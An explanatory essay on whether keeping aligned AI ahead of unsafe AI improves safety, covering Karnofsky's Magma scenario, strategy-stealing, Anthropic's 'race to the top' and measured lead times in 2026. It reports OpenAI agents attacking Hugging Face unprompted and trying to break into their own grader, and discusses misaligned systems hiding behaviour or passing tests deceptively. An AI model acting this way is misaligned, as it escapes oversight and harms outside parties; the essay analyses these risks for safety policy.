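# Keeping Aligned AI More Capable Than Unsafe AI, and Whether a Lead Speeds Up the Race

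## What a capability lead is and why safety might depend on one

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most human work. Many researchers, and some of these companies' leaders, think such systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by acting against human interests. One proposed protection is to keep safe systems more capable than unsafe ones. Careful developers would then have stronger tools for defence and some time to spare.

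A careful developer seems to lose whether it stops or continues. Stopping may leave the field to developers who care less about safety, while continuing may make everyone go faster, including them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, concedes the point about his own firm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a company with good safety practices has more influence over the others when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

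### The basic terms

The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Comparing the products on sale can miss the frontier because companies hold some systems back. Anthropic, for example, limited the release of its Mythos model in 2026 because of the cybersecurity threats it posed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

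*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People usually picture systems that automate scientific and technical research, including AI research. When AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, the process is called *recursive self-improvement*.

An *aligned system* reliably does what its developers and users legitimately intend, including when nobody is watching it. The last condition is hard to meet because developers train a system partly by penalising the bad behaviour they notice, which might teach it to stop the behaviour or to hide it. The two can look the same from outside, so a system may behave well enough to sell and still not be aligned. An alignment method that works on this year's system may also fail on a stronger one.

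A *race* here means a contest in which each side gives up safety or goes faster because it fears that another will finish first. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the best-known formal model of the problem, assumes that the first very powerful AI will transform the world, which gives every team a reason to finish first even if it has to skimp on precautions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a problem from game theory in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

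Many people inside the companies describe their position in similar terms. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

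Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, disagrees with this account of why developers hurry. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that the AI race is not a coordination problem. The disagreement matters because a developer that would go just as fast with nobody behind it is not racing in the sense defined above, and a rival's promise to slow down would not change its pace.

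Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" to mean competition over safety practices, in which companies copy one another's good habits because job candidates and customers reward them. Amodei explicitly denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

A *capability lead* is how far one developer's or country's best system is ahead of a rival's. One can measure it in ability, for example by the share of a set of tasks each system completes, or in *lead time*, the number of months the rival would need to reach the leader's present level.

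A lead can stay the same length in time while growing much larger in capability. Suppose that ability, on some scale, doubles every four months, and that a rival is four months behind. The rival's system is then half as capable as the leader's. If progress speeds up until ability doubles every month, a rival still four months behind has a system only a sixteenth as capable. This is one reason recursive self-improvement comes up so often in arguments about leads.

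Lead time can also be much shorter than the time the leader took to develop its model, because a follower need not repeat all of the leader's work. The follower can train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, which cheaply passes on part of the ability (*distillation*), or it can steal the leader's model. If the leader publishes an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, its lead in that particular system ends on the day of release.

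### Company leads, national leads and the lead of safe systems

"Leading in AI" is a loose phrase. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about education and AI, asks which capabilities the leader leads on, by how much and for how long. One could also ask who or what is ahead of whom, and people who argue about leads and safety often have different answers in mind.

People sometimes use "lead" to mean one company's lead over another. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, its main American rival, it takes customers, revenue and perhaps influence over the industry's habits from OpenAI, but the United States' position relative to China doesn't change.

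A national lead depends on the best systems within a country's borders, whichever firm built them, and its defenders care about it mostly for military and political reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies slow down together, promising extra time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Amodei thus treats commercial advantage and the national lead as separate. A national lead in AI also differs from a lead in power. Bauschard points to manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances, and asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would turn into military domination at all.

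The argument from safety concerns a third kind of lead, that of all safe systems taken together over unsafe ones. To estimate it, one would add up the aligned systems in use, the computers that run them, and the people and institutions that work with them, then compare the total with the equivalent for unsafe systems. No company or country owns this lead, and rivals may hold it jointly. If a cautious company drops from first place to third, the lead doesn't shrink as long as the two that passed the company are equally cautious. A company may be a year ahead of everyone else and still add nothing to the lead of safe systems if its best model is misaligned, because that model counts as unsafe.

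A developer who defends its own lead on safety grounds is claiming both that the world is safer when safe systems are ahead and that its own systems are safer than those of whoever would otherwise lead. A government that defends a national lead on the same grounds has to make a similar second claim about its country's developers. The second claim is about particular organisations and their conduct, so the general case for keeping safe systems ahead does not establish it.

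Safe systems might have more total capability than unsafe ones even if the single most capable system is unsafe. Whether many safe systems can hold off a more capable unsafe one depends on the kind of attack. If defenders have already found and repaired most of the weaknesses in their software, an attacker has little to exploit. But an engineered pathogen may be cheap to make and extremely expensive to protect against, so even a large majority of safe systems might not be enough.

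### Action risk and inaction risk

A careful developer close to transformative AI faces both *action risk*, the risk that its own system causes a catastrophe, and *inaction risk*, the risk that someone less careful deploys a dangerous system while the developer waits. Refusing to build would remove action risk but would not reduce inaction risk, and might increase it.

An invented example shows how making a system safer can conflict with releasing it before a rival's. A careful developer has a system it could release today, with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Six more months of testing and repair would cut that chance to 2%. A careless rival is four months behind and will release its system as soon as it can. The rival's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if the world is unprepared, but only 5% if the careful developer's system is already out and helping people strengthen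 their defences.

If the careful developer releases now, the chance of a catastrophe from one system or the other is about 14.5%. Waiting the full six months makes its own system far safer, cutting its action risk by four-fifths, but the rival then releases first, with no defences in place. The total chance of a catastrophe rises to about 16.7%.

If the careful developer has an eight-month lead, it can do all of its testing, release at 2% and still be two months ahead of the rival, and the total falls to about 6.9%. Neither system has changed, so the whole improvement comes from lead time, and only because the developer uses that time for safety.

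But the rival may speed up. Suppose it learns how far behind it is, raises more money, and releases its system in five months instead of eight. The careful developer is still testing at that point, the world is again unprepared for the rival's system, and the total returns to 16.7%. If the rival sped up because the leader's progress alarmed it, the lead helped cause its own reduction.

Real developers do not have these percentages. They have to guess how safe their own system is, how safe a competitor's system is without having examined it, and what the competitor's timetable is. A company that already wants to go ahead also has an interest in concluding, "Ours is safer than theirs, so we should go ahead." Several companies can each reach this conclusion about the others.

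### Where the idea came from

The first well-known treatment of capability leads was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future, a position he called a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Superintelligence 7*, a summary by Katja Grace (2014), describes this as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much such a lead matters depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. A lead of a few months matters little if that transition takes decades, but if it takes weeks, the first project may complete it before the second has begun.

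Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in a contribution to the same piece. He argued that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so it tends to sell what it has, and the world catches up. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

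If no project can pull that far ahead, careful and careless developers will coexist, and the safe systems must stay competitive. In early 2017 Christiano turned this into a requirement on alignment research. A developer can easily avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much capability, money or time the developer gives up to make a system aligned rather than merely powerful. The field now calls this the *alignment tax*. Christiano wanted aligned AI to be as efficient as the best AI that anyone could build by any means, with the tax shrinking towards zero, as a proportion of the whole, as systems grow stronger. Otherwise, the most efficient systems would by default come from whoever was willing to accept the largest risk.

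Later writers have relaxed this requirement. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines success so that a developer can solve the problem without being able to keep pace with extremely incautious competitors. Something other than alignment research must then deal with those competitors, and a capability lead is one candidate.

People now most often picture the dilemma as a race through a minefield. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, December 2022) describes competitors who each hope to be ahead, on ground where anyone who moves too quickly can set off an explosion. A single mine can endanger all the racers, so careful racers cannot protect themselves just by avoiding mines. They have to stay far enough forward that nobody else's AI can overpower them, while going slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster themselves.

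The lead this calls for is more modest than Bostrom's. Together, cautious developers and governments need only be strong enough to stop incautious actors from deploying dangerous systems, or to limit the damage when they do. Karnofsky also developed the idea in a scenario about an *oversight body* and an imaginary company slightly ahead of its rivals. The oversight body is a public or independent organisation that tracks AI projects and can censure or stop dangerous ones, or advise governments to do so.

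For most of these years the argument was about systems that did not yet exist. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that this changed in 2026, when existing models began to behave in unexpected ways in real computing environments. In the case that alarmed the industry most, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. AI had also begun to speed up the building of its successors. In September Amodei gave these two developments as the reasons for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed within days, but The Business Times observed that their companies remained fierce rivals of Anthropic and of each other, with Chinese firms competing hard against all three.

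## The argument for keeping aligned systems ahead

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) develops the argument through a scenario about an imaginary AI company called Magma, a name he borrowed from Ajeya Cotra. He calls the method "nearcasting", which means assuming that transformative AI arrives very soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and asking what the people involved should do.

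### Magma's lead

Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, and it has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system. The obvious way to train one is to have an AI attempt many kinds of task and reward the results that people like. Karnofsky assumes that the most straightforward version of this would produce systems that try to overpower humanity, and that penalties would mostly teach them to hide their attempts. Magma therefore faces both action risk and inaction risk. It aims to lower the odds that a less cautious developer causes a catastrophe, without causing one itself.

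Karnofsky assumes Magma's lead without asking how Magma got ahead or how that affected its competitors. He also assumes that Magma both means well and acts well, and that the oversight body in the story trusts it. He admits the setup is rosy and says he chose it to bring out as many useful strategies as possible. The scenario is therefore good evidence about what a careful leader could do with a lead, but it provides no evidence about whether a real company should try to get one.

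Karnofsky divides the story into three phases. The first lasts until Magma has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, including any period when it has a powerful system it can't yet trust. Magma's main work in this phase is alignment. It also needs security strong enough to prevent theft and contain its own untrusted systems. It publishes evidence about the dangers, along with methods for reducing them, but withholds information that would mostly help others build faster.

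Magma can also seek deals with other developers, including mergers. If rivals owned shares in Magma, they would gain from its success and have less reason to rush. Karnofsky thinks such deals could become easier once one company is clearly likely to get there first, because when he wrote, companies had very different ideas about which of them would matter. A visible lead would then reduce the pressure to race, but it could just as easily alarm the other companies, and the scenario gives no basis for predicting which would happen.

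In the second phase, Magma has a transformative system it can trust, but other developers may still deploy dangerous ones. Magma uses its system for defence and keeps improving it so that aligned systems remain more capable than the alternatives. This phase could last much longer than Magma's original lead time if those improvements keep it ahead.

The third phase starts when misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere. People are now the main danger. Some governments or groups may use obedient AI to seize power, and Karnofsky imagines several of them making credible attempts at permanent global dominance. A large lead protected people from misaligned AI in earlier phases, but it could now threaten them, because a developer or country that still has one would be well placed to make such an attempt.

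### How the advantage is supposed to last

A single safe system would protect the world only until someone built a stronger unsafe one. Karnofsky's hope is that the advantage renews itself:

1. Careful developers release a powerful, safe system before more dangerous developers can release anything comparable.
2. People see that the system is not dangerous, so they use it widely, and money, computers and other resources flow towards it.
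3. The developers use the system and those resources for research towards a more advanced system that is also safe.
4. They release that system while they are still ahead, and the process repeats.

The advantage belongs to careful developers as a group. Karnofsky's condition for it is that the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind the safety effort, must be "at least as powerful (in aggregate)" as the less safe systems that others might deploy. He expects what this requires to keep changing, with each round of defence holding off the danger for a while and giving careful developers time to prepare the next.

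The most immediate use for the advantage is to make the world harder to attack. Aligned systems can find and fix security holes before hostile ones exploit them, and can power tools that watch for dangerous activity by misaligned AI or by people using AI. A misaligned system that tried to earn money or gain influence would also have to compete with capable aligned systems doing the same jobs, which would lower its chance of success and the profit a reckless developer could expect from releasing it.

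Hardening of this kind mostly gains time, and Karnofsky thinks some other uses of AI could reduce the risk more decisively. AI could speed up alignment research, which would make the leader's next system safer and, if the leader shared the results, its rivals' systems too. It could demonstrate to skeptics the conditions under which AI becomes dangerous. It could also help companies and governments design ways to monitor one another without revealing trade secrets, or give good advice about the overall situation. He also lists helping governments enforce agreements, including by military means, which he says raises many concerns of its own.

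Sharing alignment methods can help safe systems stay ahead of unsafe ones even when it doesn't help the company that shares them. Suppose Magma gives a rival a technique that makes the rival's next model safe. Magma's lead over that rival stays the same, or shrinks a little if the technique also makes models more useful. But the rival's next model, which would have been a powerful unsafe system, is now a safe one. A company that kept its alignment methods secret to protect its own lead would make it harder for safe systems to stay ahead, which is the goal it might use to justify that lead.

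### Copying the other side's strategy

Christiano proposed in 2019 that aligned systems might be able to compete with unaligned ones even without extending their lead. He called the idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*, after a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

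Christiano's version is about "flexible influence" over the future, meaning influence that is useful for many different goals. Humans need this flexibility because they haven't yet decided what they want the long-run future to look like. An unaligned AI may want things that no human wants, but almost any goal is easier to reach with money, computers, knowledge and allies. Its best plans for getting these resources should also work for an aligned AI gathering them for people.

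Suppose that humans with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the unaligned AI, and have every group follow the unaligned AI's strategy. All 100 players would then have equal resources and the same strategy, so each could expect to end up with 1% of the influence, and the humans together would keep 99%. The humans could probably do better by cooperating, for example to shut the unaligned AI down.

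The calculation works only while humans hold a majority of the resources. If the unaligned AI had 60%, humans could not form even one group of the same size, and only the AI could carry out any plan that needed that many resources.

The argument also requires aligned AI to be as good as unaligned AI at every kind of thinking that matters. If developers can make an AI excellent at weapons design but can't get one to give trustworthy long-range advice, an unaligned system can use a plan that the aligned systems can't find. The alignment tax matters here because even a modest handicap would let the unaligned share grow.

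A cautious owner might also stop their own AI from copying a good strategy by forbidding any plan they don't understand, and some of the best plans may be too subtle for anyone to understand. Christiano replies that the owner would give a broad instruction, something like "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it", rather than a narrow one such as "start a car company". The AI could then use plans the owner could not have devised. But this makes alignment matter even more, because the owner may be unable to tell whether they are still in control, and would have to trust the AI's judgement on a question that a misaligned AI would lie about.

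Christiano himself has also warned that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This would shrink humans' majority share of resources without anyone having to defeat them. He also accepts that an AI that cares more about the distant future than people do could gain some ground by saving while they spend, though he regards this as a one-time advantage.

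The assumption is less demanding than Karnofsky's loop in one respect. It requires that most resources be controlled by people whose AI is both aligned and about as good as anyone else's, but not that any particular company be first or that the most capable system in the world be safe. If Christiano is right, several careful developers of roughly equal ability could be enough, which weakens the case for any one of them pulling ahead.

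### When attack is cheaper than defence

The strategy-stealing argument treats the future as something that the players divide between them. This assumption fails when one player can destroy what they are dividing. For example, keeping 99% of the influence doesn't protect people if the other 1% is enough to kill everyone.

The lead that defenders need depends heavily on how much harder it is to block an attack than to make one. In a crude model, blocking an attack takes *r* times the resources of making it, and each side uses everything it has. Defenders then need at least *r*/(1 + *r*) of all resources to block the attackers. That share is 50% if defence and attack take equal resources, 90% if defence takes nine times as much, and 99.5% if it takes 199 times as much. No realistic lead gives careful developers 99.5% of the world's resources.

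The ratio is much lower for software than for engineered pathogens, so Karnofsky's argument looks best for software. Before releasing a program, its owner can search it for flaws with the same AI tools an attacker would use. A safe system with a few months' lead could therefore repair many holes before a comparable unsafe system existed. A lead helps much less against a pathogen. Months of warning are useful for making vaccines and protective equipment, but billions of people would still need to receive them.

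A willingness to accept terrible outcomes can also give the unsafe side an advantage. An AI that doesn't need breathable air or a working food supply can threaten to ruin both. Aligned systems could make the same threat, but nobody would believe them, because carrying it out would harm the people they serve. A government or terrorist group that is prepared to lose a large part of its own population has the same advantage.

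Karnofsky allows that even the best safe systems might be unable to contain the harm from unsafe ones. In that case, he thinks the oversight body, with help from Magma, should urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects, if necessary by cyberattack or the threat of military force. As a last resort, he can imagine Magma deploying a system that has a real chance of being catastrophically misaligned, because someone else is about to deploy a worse one. This is an uncomfortable result, since an argument for keeping safe systems ahead becomes an argument for releasing one that may not be safe. Karnofsky wants a high bar for this decision because every developer is biased in favour of going first.

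### Can the leader tell that its system is aligned?

Every step of the loop depends on the developer knowing that its system is safe. If the developer is wrong, wide use gives a misaligned system access to more computers and more people, and the developer then uses that system to design its successor. Being ahead makes the mistake worse, because there may be no aligned system of similar ability to catch it.

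AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares the situation to a "Trojan horse race", in which several cities each strain to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. The people are racing, but whether it is in their interest to win depends on what is inside the horse. AI Impacts points out that "we are in a race" doesn't justify taking risks unless the incentives, and not just people's behavior, have the structure of a race.

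Testing helps less than one might expect. Suppose a careful company thinks its new system has an 80% chance of being aligned and a careless rival's has a 60% chance. It has a test that aligned systems pass 90% of the time and misaligned ones pass 40% of the time. The company's system has an 80% chance of passing, which would raise the company's confidence in it to 90%. But there is a 20% chance that the system fails, which should lower that confidence to 40%, well below the 60% for the rival's system. The argument for being first would then imply that the more careful company should hold back, which might be very hard after spending billions of dollars to get there.

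The test may also be uninformative. If misaligned systems can recognise it and behave well until it is over, they might pass 90% of the time too. A pass would then leave the company's estimate unchanged at 80%.

Karnofsky suggested several ways around this. Developers could break difficult work into pieces small enough for people to check, or set AI systems to criticise one another's reasoning. They could search for unusual situations in which a system misbehaves and train it on those. They could also try to read a system's internal workings directly, which in 2022 they could barely do. He saw no path that would clearly and robustly give a system any of the properties he wanted, such as honesty or a willingness to let people switch it off, and recommended trying for all of them at once. He thought the risk was serious but not inevitable.

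The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026 counts against this premise. Amodei writes that the agents also tried to break into the program grading their performance, and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. If a system can tamper with its own grades, its developer can't rely on them to decide whether to release it. He warns against treating the attack as one company's failure, since similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could, within six to twelve months, take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

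Developers can sometimes find out that a system is misaligned. They discovered this incident and studied it, and they can learn a lot from systems that misbehave before they are powerful enough to do great harm. But a frontier company had still built a system that was badly misaligned in at least some circumstances.

### Trust, resources and the next system

Even if the leader has an aligned system and knows it, the loop works only if customers recognise this and buy from the leader. But customers see only how a product behaves, and a misaligned system may behave well enough to sell. If it costs less than the aligned one or refuses fewer requests, customers might buy it instead. Outside testing or legal requirements could help buyers tell the difference, but then the loop depends on institutions as well as the leader's own work.

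Moving from one safe system to the next depends on timing. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes a common version of the plan, in which developers build an AI that is expert in AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy a more general system. The plan is attractive because research is a narrower job than everything humans can do, so such an AI should have fewer ways to cause harm. The essay supports using AI for safety research but argues that the plan probably won't work as stated, partly because it predicts no single moment when very general AI arrives and no clear gap in which the AI scientist could finish its work first.

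This objection applies less to Karnofsky's version. He dislikes talk of "solving" alignment because he expects a new alignment problem at each level of capability. A safe system only has to help with the next level up, but it must be useful for alignment research before systems of its generation become dangerous, and it must be able to check its successor. Karnofsky counts the possibility of big, fast jumps in capability among the most important uncertainties, and regards it as central to the thinking of people who most confidently expect failure. The check may work if the new system is only slightly more capable than the one checking it, but after a large jump the older system would probably understand too little to check the new one reliably.

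The resources also have to go into safety. A leader with more customers can afford more alignment research, but nothing in the loop prevents it from spending the money on a more powerful model instead, and its investors may prefer that. Karnofsky stipulates that his hypothetical company, Magma, uses its advantage well.

### The "race to the top"

This argument is easy to confuse with Anthropic's "race to the top", which also gives a careful company a reason to build powerful AI. In the race to the top, any protection comes from the company influencing its competitors to build more carefully too, rather than from the careful side having better systems, as in Karnofsky's loop.

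Amodei uses hiring as an example of how this is supposed to work. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public reports on risk help outsiders judge the whole industry.

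This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he has an obvious interest in its being true. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit the culture, so they have a reason to praise the practice whether or not it affected their decision. That would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

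Amodei says the race to the top doesn't require being first. A footnote to his November essay states that it "still works to some extent" for a company that is behind, only less powerfully. Mowshowitz picks up on this, arguing that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also run its race to the top, and so encourages its competitors in both. He considers Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, which makes this a poor tradeoff, especially if a company in second place could have much of the same good influence. The claim that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence is Mowshowitz's, while Amodei admits only that being ahead speeds up the field.

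Mowshowitz had made a similar complaint in January 2026 in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his review of an earlier essay by Amodei. He argues that Amodei in effect affirmed a commitment to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. Amodei does use this inaction risk argument, mostly about countries. In the November essay he writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that carefully built AI will probably be among the best tools for defending against AI built carelessly. He therefore holds a version of Karnofsky's argument as well as the race to the top argument, and rebutting one does not rebut the other.

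Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why Anthropic would find this out in time, or why it would then stop. The objection also applies to Magma, though because Magma is hypothetical, Karnofsky could stipulate that it notices the problem.

The two strategies can conflict. If the race to the top succeeds, competitors become nearly as careful as the leader, and it matters much less which of them is ahead. A company that followed this reasoning should be willing to give up some of its lead for a safety practice that others would copy. Amodei says that Anthropic has done so many times, giving up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. Mowshowitz sees a more mixed record, in which the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

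## How large leads are and how they are lost

In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a transformative system. Few real developers have a lead that long. In late 2026 the top American companies are usually a few months apart, and most estimates put Chinese and open-weight models between three months and a year behind them. Estimates of these gaps depend on who is measuring, which tests they use, and whether they count models the public can't use.

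### Counting the months

According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, measures how long open-weight models take to match closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. For each open-weight model, he finds the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score and counts the days between the two releases. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one number. He uses one frozen version of the index because the company often changes its tests and scores from different versions aren't comparable.

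On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on this index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out that week.

Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when it was released. Over the following month, its lag grew by a day every day only because time passed, and the open-weight lag will keep growing this way until someone releases a better open model. A gap quoted just before a follower's release can therefore look much longer than one quoted just after.

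*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes lead time from the gaps that are usually published. Lead time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, while published gaps usually measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The two are equal only if both sides keep moving at the same pace. Suppose a leader starts three months ahead and then works at double speed, while the follower keeps to its old pace. After a year, the follower is at a level the leader passed seven and a half months earlier, but it needs another fifteen months to reach the leader's current level. A developer planning six months of safety testing needs to know its lead time, which is a forecast.

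### The gaps in late 2026

In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. It measured the four-month gap as 8 points on its own index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested slightly older open models that summer and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch's estimate falls within AISI's summer range, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is still closing.

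This lag is roughly how long defenders can use the best closed models before anyone can download something comparable. Even a model six months behind can do damage. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

The measured size of a lead also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and estimates that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so public tests may understate the gap.

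An open-weight model is also of limited use to someone who can't run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a September 2026 Mozilla study in which the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top. Mozilla suggests running the larger Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips. A government or large company can get that hardware, but a lone attacker would have to rent it or use a weaker model.

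Estimates of the American lead over China vary more. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In November, Amodei wrote that American frontier labs rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, or one another by more than a few months, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the lead over China is larger than Amodei says, especially when judged by whether China could advance the frontier by itself.

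The lead among American companies changed hands in the autumn. In September Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google had taken first place on its index, with a model open only to selected users. Three weeks later Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis ranked behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's first place had lasted less than three weeks, so no company could have planned six months of testing around it.

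Which of these three companies is in front may not matter much for the lead of safe systems. The open-weight followers are a bigger concern. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the dangerous requests it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The test measures safeguards against misuse, so a model could fail it without having hostile aims of its own.

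### What a few months are worth

Converting a lead in months into a lead in ability requires a measure of ability that grows at a known rate. The usual choice is the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached up to 27 hours.

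If the doubling continues at that rate, a lead of *m* months is worth a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in time horizon:

| Follower's lag | Leader's horizon compared with follower's | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 22 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours |

A three-month lead matters a lot for a job that takes a skilled person 20 hours, because the leader's model can probably do it and the follower's probably can't. The lead matters much less for jobs that take 2 hours or 200 hours.

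These numbers are imprecise. METR (2026) put the horizon of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Errors have typically been about a factor of two in each direction. At the current pace, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so the uncertainty about one model is about as large as many of the leads people want to measure. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

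METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a computer can grade. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when their work is graded as a whole. A time horizon 1.8 times as long also doesn't mean a system is 1.8 times better at designing vaccines or stopping an attack.

Growth rates are also uncertain. Mozilla used METR's data to estimate that open models were doubling their time horizons every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in roughly a year. But METR later measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for public models, shorter than Mozilla's estimate for either group, which suggests that closed models are improving faster than this forecast assumes.

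### Models the public can't see

All of these comparisons use released models, so they miss part of the frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. It then adds two months, the writer's own guess, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly.

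Estimates of the speed of progress also depend on whether they include unreleased models. Anthropic's published figures suggested that it was improving its models about 1.7 times as fast as before. Including newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that there was no lasting acceleration.

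This makes a lead hard for rivals and governments to judge. It also means a developer can be far ahead without the world being any better defended, because a model kept inside the company can't repair anyone else's software unless the company arranges it.

### How followers catch up

ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to cyclists "drafting" behind the leader, where there is less wind. Distillation is one form of drafting, but a follower can also read about a method that works, hire someone who knows it, or wait until the training data the leader bought becomes cheaper.

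The oldest way to lose a lead is through published ideas. A follower may gain a lot just from learning that something is possible. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI announced its first one, o1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). A leader can slow this by publishing less, but then outsiders know less about its systems. In 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one skeptic who replied that the report "is missing too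 much". Anthropic's reason may well have been sound, but readers now have to take METR's word on the important question of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

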